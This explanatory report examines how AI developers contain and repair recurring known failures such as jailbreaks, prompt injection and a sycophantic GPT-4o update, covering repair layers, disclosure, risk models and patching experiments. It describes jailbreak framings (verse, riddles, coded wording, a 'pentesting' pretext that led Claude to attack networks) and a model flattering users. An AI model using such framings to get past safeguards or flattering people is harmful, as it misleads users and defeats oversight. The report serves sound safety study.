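# When a known AI failure recurs after public disclosure: what counts as adequate remediation

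## What a known failure is, and what a developer can do about it

A known failure of an AI system is a specific unwanted behaviour that somebody has reported to the developer or made public. For example, a chatbot may explain how to hide a bomb when the request is written as a poem, or an email assistant may follow instructions that a stranger hid in a message. Such failures often recur, meaning that the behaviour returns after the developer announces a fix. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, went on producing sexualised images of real people after its owner announced restrictions. Remediation is everything the developer does about the failure: containing it, repairing it, testing the repair, telling those affected and watching for its return.

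### How developers build a language model and what they wrap around it

Developers train a language model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. In the first stage, pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples of text and other content through a network and adjust its weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge and few restrictions on its output.

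Post-training then shapes how the model answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company behind ChatGPT does this. Engineers first train the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals rates the model's answers and the engineers update the weights to make higher-rated answers more likely. Developers train refusals through the same process, showing the model thousands of requests it should turn down. They rely on this training to extend to requests that weren't among the examples, but *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (a New York Times report in The Star, May 2026) explains that it does so only partly.

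The public uses systems built around one or more models. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. The developer places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's first message. Safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models, read requests or answers and block those they rate as harmful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses classifiers to trigger extra instructions during a conversation (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). Developers also use account controls such as bans. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

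A developer can therefore repair a failure in a different layer from the one where it started. For example, a classifier may block an answer that results from bad training. For the same reason, there is often no faulty line of code to correct. OpenAI gave this reason for excluding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) from an earlier bug-bounty programme, writing that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

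### Why the same input can fail once and pass the next time

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software randomly picks one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. Because of this randomness, the model may refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time.

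Some variation remains even when the temperature is set to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to server load. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the software picks, and the two answers then diverge.

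*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested how consistently four open models refuse harmful requests. Each model received 876 requests, each under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and another model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests changed label at least once. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did, though some of those changes were errors by the labelling model. For one of the four, Llama 3.1 8B, a single test matched the result of repeated testing 92.5% of the time. The percentages do not carry over to a commercial product, because these were small models without classifiers around them, and requests for copyrighted text changed label far more often than any other kind. The method still applies to commercial products, and a repaired system passing a test once is weak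 evidence that the repair works.

A few tests without a failure are weak evidence that a repair worked. If the failure still occurs on 2% of attempts, and attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is 0.98 to the power *n*, which is 98% for one test and about 36% for fifty. A tester needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, while a million users who each try once will produce it about 20,000 times.

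Developers must also decide how often a reported failure has to occur before it counts. In the safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March, a report of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads and then follows) qualifies only if the attack works at least half the time. This is a sensible rule for sorting reports, but an attack that succeeds one time in ten can be real, and known to the person who found it, without qualifying.

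### Instances, failure classes and the ways a failure returns

A single report describes an instance, in which a particular prompt produced a particular output on a particular product. The failure class is the set of all inputs and settings that produce the same unwanted behaviour for the same underlying reason. Researchers in Italy used the bomb poem mentioned above, among other prompts, to fool 31 AI systems. A filter that recognised that poem would deal with the instance, but other poems could still fool the systems.

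Deciding how wide a class of failures is takes judgement, because nobody can read the underlying reason directly off the model. The poem might belong to a class of requests in verse, or to a much wider class of requests in figurative language. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives some support for the wider reading. It reports that attackers got past an earlier generation of classifiers with metaphors and riddles, and by having the model write "food flavorings" to mean chemical reagents. A developer that draws the class narrowly can call the next failure new, even if a critic who draws it widely would call it a recurrence.

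The width of a failure class differs from the breadth of a jailbreak, which Anthropic uses to judge the jailbreak's severity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unblock a wide range of harmful behaviours. A jailbreak that is narrow in this sense can still have hundreds of possible wordings.

Failures come back in four ways, which an invented case can illustrate. A household chatbot, asked for a strong bathroom cleaner, recommends mixing two products that together give off a poisonous gas. A user reports it, and the developer announces a fix.

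- The same instance returns. Another user types the reported question word for word, and on the eighth attempt the dangerous recipe appears.
- A variant gets through. A variant is a changed form of the reported failure that gets past the fix, and here a user asks for the recipe as a limerick.
- An uncovered product surface still has the failure. The website now refuses, but the kitchen speaker that runs on the same model reads the recipe aloud.
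- A later release brings a regression, the loss of a behaviour that an earlier version had right. Six months on, the developer ships a friendlier model, and the original question works again.

Tests can separate these routes. *Rapid Response* (2024), an experiment on quick repairs for jailbreaks, tested each repair on attacks that used a strategy the defender had already seen, and then on unseen variants of that strategy. For each set, it measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. A developer that publishes only the first rate has not shown how well its repair works against variants.

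Product surfaces are harder to keep track of. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, note that "Claude" covers several model families, versions and modes, available through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the reporting forms they examined ask only for the model's name or leave the details to free text, so a developer may not learn where else to look for the failure. A test may also cover only one surface. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer five biological safety questions, but accepted attempts only in the desktop version of Codex, its coding tool.

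OpenAI reported that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, caused a regression that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests tracked it. Several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, seem to have caused the regression in combination.

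### The available repairs, from shallow to deep

Developers rarely publish how long a repair took, so any time in this list without an actual case beside it is an estimate based on the work involved.

1. Blocking an input. The developer adds the reported prompt, or a pattern that matches it, to a filter. This takes minutes or hours and leaves the model as it was, along with every rewording that the pattern misses. Because obfuscation or indirect phrasing often defeats text filters, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends them only as one part of a larger stack of defences.

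2. Changing the instructions. A new system prompt can go live the same day. OpenAI concluded on a Sunday that its sycophantic update was unacceptable and changed the prompt late that night, which by its account mitigated much of the damage. The trained tendency stays in the weights, and any product that runs the same model under a different prompt gains nothing.

3. Adding or retuning a safety classifier. This takes days to weeks. Anthropic did it for Claude Fable 5 in under three weeks, at the price of more false refusals, meaning harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. The model behind the classifier can still produce the material. Classifiers also age: a jailbreak detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), trained on one month of labelled data, lost quality over the following nine months as attackers changed their methods, although its error rates stayed fairly low.

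4. Attaching a small module. Engineers freeze the model's weights and train a small set of additional ones that shift its behaviour. The work probably takes days, much of it testing. Like the filter, the new prompt and the classifier, the module is a patch, a narrow repair made without retraining, and the old behaviour remains wherever the module is not running.

5. Further training. The developer works the failure and a better response into another round of post-training, then tests and releases the new version. Weeks is a fair guess, given that OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Further training changes what the model tends to do. It usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place for some future jailbreak to reach, and as the sycophancy episode showed, it can disturb behaviour that nobody meant to touch.

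6. Removing a capability. Switching off a tool takes hours, and Anthropic built in the option to disable Claude's control of a computer for accounts that showed signs of misuse. Taking knowledge out of the model itself is much slower. Engineers must either train a finished model until it no longer shows the knowledge or pre-train a new one on filtered data, which means weeks or months of computing again. Neighbouring knowledge stays, and a skilled user may be able to rebuild the missing part from it.

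7. Restricting access. The developer bans accounts or limits the model to vetted customers, within hours or days. The failure stays fully intact for everyone still admitted. The New York Times report adds that companies have an enormous volume of activity to watch and are wary of shutting out legitimate users.

8. Withdrawing the model. OpenAI's return to the previous GPT-4o took about 24 hours. This removes the failure from the developer's own servers, together with everything else the model did well, and the older version that takes its place has faults of its own. A developer that has published a model's weights for download does not have the option at all, since it cannot recall the copies.

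Deeper measures are not always slower. The quickest measures are at both ends of the list and the slow ones are in the middle, so a developer can often contain a failure within a day but still need weeks to repair it. OpenAI, for example, used a prompt change on Sunday night and a rollback on Monday to contain the failure. It did the longer work afterwards, including adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

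A developer may also decide to leave a failure alone, so an open loophole does not by itself prove neglect. Researchers at the security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if they told it they were "pentesting" (testing the network's defences with a simulated attack). They informed Anthropic, but the loophole was still open weeks later. Closing it might have stopped some criminals, but also companies checking their own networks. Eshed, LayerX's chief executive, expects a large number of attacks to force a rethink.

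### Private reports, publication and notice

Someone who finds a failure can publish it or report it privately, through a form or a bounty programme. Private reporting usually means agreeing to keep the details confidential while the developer works on the problem. OpenAI's earlier bounty rules required researchers to wait until the company authorised release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Those rules covered conventional security holes, and OpenAI directed people to report jailbreaks through a separate feedback form. Its 2026 safety bounty still excludes jailbreaks in general, though the company runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms.

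Private reporting currently works poorly. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that three allowed anonymous reports and nine provided for public disclosure. Many researchers did not know which channels existed, and many jailbreaks end up on social media. The same study found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models may share the flaw, so anyone who finds a failure shared by several models has to notify each company separately.

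Publishing a failure raises the danger because more people learn how to reproduce it. In its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, published in July 2026, Anthropic makes "discoverability" one of four scores. A technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero, even though the model behaves the same way in both cases. Silence also does harm, since other developers cannot fix a failure they have not heard of and users cannot take precautions. It doesn't guarantee that nobody else knows about the failure either, because some people who discover jailbreaks keep them private so that companies will not fix them.

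Publication also changes what the developer can be said to know. In law, a party has notice of a danger if it knew about the danger before the harm occurred, or if the law treats it as having known. A private report gives the developer actual knowledge from a certain date, though outsiders may never see the proof. After wide publication, a developer will find it hard to plead ignorance even if it received no report, since a court may hold that a careful company would have seen the coverage. Someone who reports one poem has given the developer notice of that poem. Whether the developer then also has notice of limericks or riddles depends on how broadly one defines the failure class, so an engineer's judgement about underlying causes can become part of a legal dispute about what the developer knew.

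An engineer judges a repair by whether it covers the whole class of failure and whether it lasts. A court or regulator is more likely to ask whether the developer's response was reasonable given what it knew at the time. These judgments can differ. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and if that is right, a careful developer will sometimes see a failure return after doing everything that could fairly be expected of it. A careless developer may block a single prompt, test the fix once, and by luck see no recurrence for a year.

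## Theory: why patches leave gaps, and how fast a repair must be

Anthropic is not alone in doubting that a model can ever be fully robust to jailbreaks. In June 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, announced a mathematical argument for this view by one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) concludes that no finite set of safeguards can stop every prompt that might be written by an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and keeps changing the prompt until something gets through. Even if this is right, a developer can still influence how often failures return and how long they go unfixed.

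### The argument that no finite set of safeguards is enough

Vassilev starts from a policy, meaning the developer's rules about which prompts to block, and the "checkers" that enforce it. Checkers include filters, safety classifiers, refusal training and monitoring. The proof's main premises are that every checker works by computation and that prompts can be any length.

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose there were only finitely many, and take the longest. Put a harmless question about the weather in front of it, followed by "Ignore this", and the result is a longer forbidden prompt.
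2. Choose a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is more than *n* bits long". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of that statement. The program has to contain the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits (20 bits for a million), plus a fixed amount of code. For a large *n*, the program is far shorter than *n* bits.
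4. If this program ever output a prompt, a short program would have produced something that the checker had just certified no short program could produce. The search therefore never ends, and the checker can't verify the statement for any forbidden prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

This adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. A second theorem covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite but far too large to test them all.

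Vassilev infers that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this last step is weaker than the proof. The unverifiable statements concern the length of the programs that output a prompt, not how harmful the prompt is or whether a filter would miss it. The theorem also holds for a filter that no jailbreak can evade because it refuses every prompt.

The same paper also makes an informal argument about language, which supports the conclusion better. In one of its examples, the request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief. A useful system has to answer some ambiguous requests, and some of the people sending them will have bad intentions. Attackers can also create ambiguity with verse, role-play, extreme politeness or a conversation that escalates slowly. The metaphors and riddles that beat Anthropic's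 earlier classifiers fit this account.

Even on its strongest reading, the proof shows only that a successful prompt exists. That prompt could be a jailbreak that a teenager finds in ten minutes or one that takes a team of specialists a year, so developers cannot use the proof to estimate how likely or how harmful any particular failure is. Repairs can still be useful. Vassilev points out that the proof gives no method for finding the prompts, and that a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones.

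NIST therefore recommends permanent red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do), continuous updates and quick recovery from successful attacks. The aim is to make new exploits require more resources than attackers have. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated red-teaming system and in October marked as complete its goal of matching its bounty participants' combined ability to find jailbreaks.

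The argument also applies only to deliberate attacks. It would not excuse the household chatbot in the earlier example for recommending the same poisonous mixture when asked the same question, because a finite rule can cover a prompt the developer already has.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

If some jailbreaks will always exist, a developer needs to know how much work an attacker must do to find one, and whether that is enough to keep the risk acceptable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a six-step method for working this out. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system stays below a stated level. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice, defined as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale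 harm.

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need to ask.
2. A red team, paid for success, tries to get the requests answered. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the model would be without safeguards. For each tester this produces a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent.
3. The developer adjusts the curves for account bans. Testers keep their accounts, but each time the system would have banned them, the developer adds the time it takes to get round a ban. A separate red team supplies that figure.
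4. The developer combines the curves into an estimate of *E*(*r*), the time an attacker needs to spend on evading the safeguards to get *r* requests answered.
5. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (*a*), the damage from a successful one (*D*), how long attackers are willing to persist, and the chance of success after a given amount of work. The safeguards enter as a delay. If *r* requests would take *r*/*Q* days on an unguarded model, where *Q* is the number of requests an attacker makes per day, the attacker now reaches the same chance of success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days.
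6. The developer calculates the expected damage per year and subtracts the damage that would have occurred had the assistant never been released. The remainder is the risk the assistant adds.

The expected damage is *R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*, where *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attacker who invests time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of time attackers will invest.

The delay reduces risk because some attackers give up before they finish. Suppose an attacker would need 20 days to get the necessary answers from an unguarded model, and evading the safeguards adds 40 days. Ten people start in a year. Five would persist for 20 days, but only one for 60. If everyone who finishes succeeds, the safeguards cut the number of successful attacks from five to one.

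The result depends heavily on the guess about persistence. If three people would hold out for 60 days, the same safeguards prevent two attacks instead of four. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they have not applied it to a real product. The model is still useful because a developer using it must state its guesses openly, where others can dispute them.

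### How patching enters the estimate

The hypothetical developer retrains the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours on new jailbreaks found by its own classifiers, in internet posts and through a bounty programme. A jailbreak that works on Monday may fail on Tuesday, and the attacker then has to spend more hours finding another. Faster patching lowers the estimated risk by adding those hours to *E*(*r*).

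A simple test would miss most of this effect, because a tester who finds a universal jailbreak could put every request through in one afternoon, before the next update. Clymer and colleagues assume that a real novice can use at most three answers a day, because the rest of the project takes up their time. In the tests, the developer therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. The attacker in the invented case would need to collect those 60 answers over about 20 rounds of patching.

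This all depends on the limit of three. If an attacker could use thirty answers a day, the deployed system would give out ten times as many answers between updates as the test allowed, and the test would have made the safeguards look stronger than they are.

When safeguards are good, testers may also find too few jailbreaks to show whether patching works. The proposed solution is for the developer to edit each discovered jailbreak into several variations and give each variation to a different member of the red team. Each tester's progress then serves as a separate trial of what might have happened after the discovery. Averaging over many trials gives a steadier result than following only the person who found the jailbreak.

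Testing a repair on edited copies of the original prompt is better than repeating that prompt, because it also checks whether the repair works on variants. But the developer chooses the edits, and if these change only a few words, the test covers a narrow part of the failure class. A patch can then do well on the test and still fail against the same trick in a different form. The copies also all come from the same prompt, so twenty of them provide less evidence than twenty jailbreaks found independently.

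When routine patching isn't enough, the safety case gives the developer one month to bring the risk back down, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access. To check that a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects.

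They describe the month as arbitrary. The underlying principle, which is more useful, is that the time allowed for a repair should depend on how long an attacker needs to turn access into harm. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. That is doubtful for a jailbreak that spreads on social media, and more attackers would shorten the time available.

### Anthropic's "rapid remediation" requirement

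Anthropic adopted a similar principle in its own rules. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains how the company protects models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic calls the protections such models need AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Under the heading "rapid remediation", the policy then in force required Anthropic to show that it would find and repair any jailbreak "promptly enough" to prevent the system from meaningfully increasing an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe.

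The requirement doesn't specify a number of days, but it covers the time taken to find a jailbreak as well as the time taken to repair it. A developer that closes every reported jailbreak within a day would still fail if attackers had typically been using them for two months before they were reported.

According to the report, Anthropic expected that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that an attack exposing a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to address. Creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but putting it into production could add days. On these figures, most of the delay comes from deployment, so faster training would hardly shorten a repair. Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most about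 37 to 73 days a year.

Anthropic has since changed the policy, describing the February 2026 version as a comprehensive rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). The version now in force, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), commits the company to maintaining or improving on the ASL-3 protections. It lists classifiers at least as robust as the original ones, access controls, red-teaming, bounties and threat intelligence (monitoring where attackers trade jailbreaks), but not rapid repair.

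The policy's recommendations for the whole industry keep part of the old idea. They call for a strong case that safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent", and a jailbreak that the developer closes within a day does not offer sustained access. But this is a weaker basis for judging a particular repair. Under the 2025 wording, a critic could ask whether Anthropic had closed a given jailbreak soon enough. The 2026 wording would let Anthropic answer that its safeguards as a whole remain hard to get around. Anthropic also says it expects to meet the recommendation but cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

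### An illustration: how many days a year a jailbreak is open

A simple calculation shows how the speed of a repair and its breadth work together. The numbers here are invented. Suppose serious jailbreaks appear *L* times a year, each stays open for *T* days, and a variant defeats the fix with probability *q*. When that happens, the failure is open for another *T* days until the next fix, which again fails with probability *q*. Each original jailbreak therefore leads to 1 + *q* + *q*² + … openings on average, and this sum equals 1/(1 − *q*). The expected open time per year is:

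*L* × *T* / (1 − *q*)

| Case | *L* | *T* (days) | *q* | Expected open days per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 60 |
| Repairs twice as fast | 6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Broader repairs | 6 | 5 | 0.2 | 37.5 |
| Faster and broader repairs | 6 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 18.75 |
| One-day patches that usually fail | 6 | 1 | 0.9 | 60 |

From this starting point, a developer gains more by repairing faster than by improving its fixes. Even perfect fixes (*q* = 0) would only reduce the open time to 30 days, which halving the repair time would also achieve. Fix quality matters more when most fixes fail. A developer that blocks each jailbreak within a day, but whose fixes fail nine times in ten, has as many open days as one that takes five days and whose fixes fail half the time. If the slower developer's fixes also failed nine times in ten, it would have 300 open days, and lowering *q*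 to 0.5 would cut them to 60.

The formula assumes that openings are independent and never overlap. When two jailbreaks are open on the same day, it counts that day twice, which is easy to correct for. If the original jailbreaks appear at random times, 60 counted days correspond to about 55 calendar days with at least one jailbreak open, and 300 to about 205.

Dependence between openings is harder to handle. An attacker who beats one fix learns something about the next, and publicity brings in more attackers, so *q* may rise with each round. But it may also fall, as Anthropic expects its system to become more robust over time because training against one category of jailbreak can help against categories not included in the training. Experiments on patches can measure *q* for particular attacks, but the result may not hold for future attackers.

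The average can also hide the most dangerous case. At the starting point, the developer should expect twelve openings a year with a total of 60 open days. These might be twelve openings of five days each, or eleven of two days and one of 38. An attacker who needs a month of help can do little with a five-day opening but could finish the project during the 38-day one. A jailbreak that somebody keeps secret is most likely to stay open that long, and the developer cannot include it in its figures until it discovers the jailbreak. A developer that reports its repair times should therefore give the longest as well as the average, and estimate when attackers could first have used each jailbreak.

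### When one brief opening is enough

A fast repair seems to help little if an attacker needs only one answer, because the attacker keeps what the model has already written even if the developer closes the jailbreak an hour later. Both safety arguments largely set this case aside. Anthropic assumed that a weapons project would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, and acknowledged that its assurance is weaker if a short exchange is enough, for example if someone obtains a complete plan and then carries it out alone. Clymer and colleagues write that a developer probably could not update its safeguards in time against a fast-acting threat, and they leave the problem open.

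How far the objection holds depends on whether an attacker is involved, and many harmful failures involve none. People ask the household chatbot about bathroom cleaners every day, and one bad answer can injure someone. Fast repair is still very valuable here, because the questions arrive at a steady rate and halving the time the failure stays open roughly halves the number of people who receive the dangerous recipe.

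Faster repair helps much less against someone who is watching for an opening and can use it at once. The number of openings, *L*/(1 − *q*), is then what matters, and it does not depend on repair time. At the starting point there are twelve openings a year, whether each lasts five days or five hours. Broader repairs that reduce *q* to 0.2 bring the number down to 7.5. Breadth therefore matters more than speed against this kind of attacker, which reverses the ranking in the table.

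Neither may be enough if the harm is severe. If each opening carried a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe, twelve openings a year would mean an annual chance of about 11%, and 7.5 would mean about 7%. No developer could defend such risks by pointing to its repair times, so it would have to prevent the openings by removing the capability, limiting access to vetted users or not releasing the model. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

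## Experiments on repairs that leave the model's weights alone

Researchers can run the same model with and without a patch to measure how often variants of the known failure get past it and how many harmless questions it blocks. Both results depend heavily on which prompts they test and on whether anyone is trying to defeat the patch.

### Collecting failures to repair

Most public collections of jailbreak prompts don't record whether a particular model falls for them, and blocking a prompt that the model already refuses doesn't show that a repair works. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) therefore collected failures they had observed. They took 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, cut them by hand to 15,314 and tested each one on eight open models. A classifier picked out 6,380 answers that were unsafe and did what the prompt asked. Another model ranked these answers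 by harmfulness by comparing them in pairs, and the researchers read the top 200 for each of the eight models and kept 50. This left 400 confirmed failures, about three quarters of which concerned weapons or hacking.

For each failure, a language model wrote 29 similar prompts, or "neighbours". Nineteen repeat the harmful request with changes such as a paraphrase, a translation or a spelling mistake. The other ten are harmless. Five keep the form of the original question but ask about something innocent, and five reuse its alarming words in an innocent question. A good patch makes the model refuse the original and the nineteen variants but still answer the ten harmless prompts.

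Harmless neighbouring prompts can matter as much as harmful ones. For the household chatbot that recommended a poisonous mixture, a harmless one might be "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" A patch that blocks this question removes a safety warning along with the recipe.

### Activation patches and the damage around them

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. When a model is about to refuse, its activations differ in a fairly consistent direction from those of a model about to comply. An activation patch pushes them in that direction while the model runs:

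*h*′ = *h* + *αr*

Here *h* is a layer's activations, *r* is the refusal direction and *α* is the strength of the push. One way to find *r* is to run the model on pairs of texts with the same prompt, one ending in a refusal and the other in compliance, and extract the main difference between their activations. The weights stay the same, so an engineer can remove the patch at any time.

Canesse and colleagues compared four methods. AST applies the same push to every prompt. CAST applies it only when the activations resemble those of harmful prompts. AlphaSteer calculates a push that should be close to zero on harmless prompts. AdaSteer adjusts the strength for each prompt and adds a second push to counteract unnecessary refusals. The main test used 50 failures for each of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives averages over the four models.

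| Patch | Harmful prompts refused (original and variants) | Harmless neighbours refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 1.6% |
| AST | 90.2% | 48.5% |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 16.9% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 10.3% |
| CAST | 72.5% | 19.7% |

Even without a patch, the models refused about 30% of the harmful prompts, because a change of wording sometimes triggered their existing refusal training. A developer that reports blocking 30% of variants after a repair may therefore have achieved nothing, so readers also need the refusal rate from before the repair.

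AST, the strongest patch, also did the most damage. On Gemma 4B, it made the model refuse 87% of the harmful prompts and 72% of the harmless ones. Such damage may not show up on a general benchmark. CAST lowered Llama 8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by only 0.07 percentage points, but raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts similar to the harmful ones from about 3% to 29%.

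Results on one model are also a poor guide to results on another, so a developer has to test a patch on the model it will protect. The researchers repeated the test on Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters. AST, the least selective patch on the small models, now blocked only 5.5% of harmless neighbours, but it stopped just 62.5% of harmful prompts. AlphaSteer stopped the most harmful prompts, at 79.7%, but blocked a quarter of harmless neighbours.

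These scores come from favourable conditions. The researchers tuned and tested the patches on the same types of neighbour, though with different prompts, and nobody wrote variants to defeat a patch. They also collected the failures at temperature zero, so the benchmark excludes failures that appear only at the more random settings of a commercial product.

### A learned prefix that carries a safety policy

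Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, placed their patch in front of the prompt. A model converts each token of text into a list of numbers before processing it, so a written instruction such as "Generate safe responses" becomes a few such lists. Training can find other lists that don't correspond to any words but steer the model better. The patch consists of 50 of these lists, which for Llama-2-7B is about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size.

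The prefix learns its policy from a safer model in two steps.

1. The researchers collect the safer model's answers to problem prompts. They adjust the prefix, and nothing else, until the patched model imitates those answers.
2. They pair each safe answer with the original model's unsafe one and adjust the prefix again to make the safe answer more likely. They discard pairs in which the difference in safety is unclear.

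Training a patch requires only the safer model's answers, so a company can use a safer model whose weights it doesn't have. Training one patch took about 1.7 hours of graphics-chip time, and the resulting file is under 5 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the full model. A company could therefore send customers a patch within hours of finding a failure.

The researchers tested the patch on versions of Gemma-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B that they had trained to be too compliant. Across 320 harmful requests, the unpatched models gave unsafe answers 68% to 70% of the time, and the patched models never did. A written safety instruction reduced the rate only to between 28% and 57%. In a second test, the researchers used three jailbreak methods to request 100 harmful behaviours. The attack success rate was 100% on every unpatched model and 0% on every patched one.

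Arif and colleagues did not adapt these attacks to the patch, though they call them adaptive. One method revised its prompts in response to the model's answers but was limited to five queries. Another was a simplified version of a published attack, and the third used ready-made templates. The researchers acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks remain an open question. The unpatched models were also unusually weak, failing every time. The experiment shows that a prefix can restore refusals to a model that has lost them, but it gives much less reason to expect that the prefix would stop a determined attacker who had already found a way past a well-defended commercial model.

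A model that refused every request would also score 0%, so the rate of false refusals is crucial. The measures of side effects were fluency and, for a separate patch against toxic language, MMLU scores. Those scores fell by 0.6 points or less on two Llama models and by 5.4 points on Aya-23. Neither measure counts refusals of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, which the activation patches made more common.

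The same study shows that one repair can weaken another. On Llama-2-7B, a prefix trained to reduce toxicity cut the share of test prompts that produced toxic text from 100% to 43%. The researchers then trained the same prefix to reduce gender bias, mixing in examples from the first task to preserve what it had learned, and the toxic share rose to 58%. In an experiment that added a third round of training, on refusing harmful requests, the toxic share ended at 85%. Training a separate prefix for each problem and using all three together was worse, at 93%.

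The newest repair, refusal of harmful requests, worked at least 94% of the time in both arrangements. A developer that tested only this repair would have missed that the first failure had largely returned. This happened without an attacker or any change to the model's weights.

### Retraining a classifier from a few examples

Developers can also retrain a safety classifier without changing the model's weights. *Rapid Response* tested how few examples this takes. Peng and co-authors started with one successful jailbreak from each of six strategies. They had a language model write 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests, then trained a classifier on these imitations and harmless queries.

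Averaged over GPT-4o and two smaller models, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies and by 93.6% on unseen variants. Across both sets, about 1.3% of attacks still succeeded when the researchers used all the imitations, compared with 12% when they only repeated the single example. Filters that matched text patterns also worked well against the original strategies, but they lost much more of their effect on variants.

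False refusals barely rose. But the researchers measured them using harmless queries from a collection that also supplied some of the training data, so the increase would probably be larger on other queries.

A 93.6% reduction also gives limited protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If an attacker has 20 variants that would all have worked before the repair, and each now has an independent 6.4% chance of success, at least one will get through about 73% of the time. The researchers prepared their variants in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how well an attacker would do after studying the retrained classifier.

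### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic used machine-written training data on a larger scale. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It permits explaining school chemistry, for example, but forbids helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model generates examples from these rules in many styles and languages, and engineers use the examples to train two classifiers. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as the protected model writes it and can stop it partway through. To cover a new type of failure, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples.

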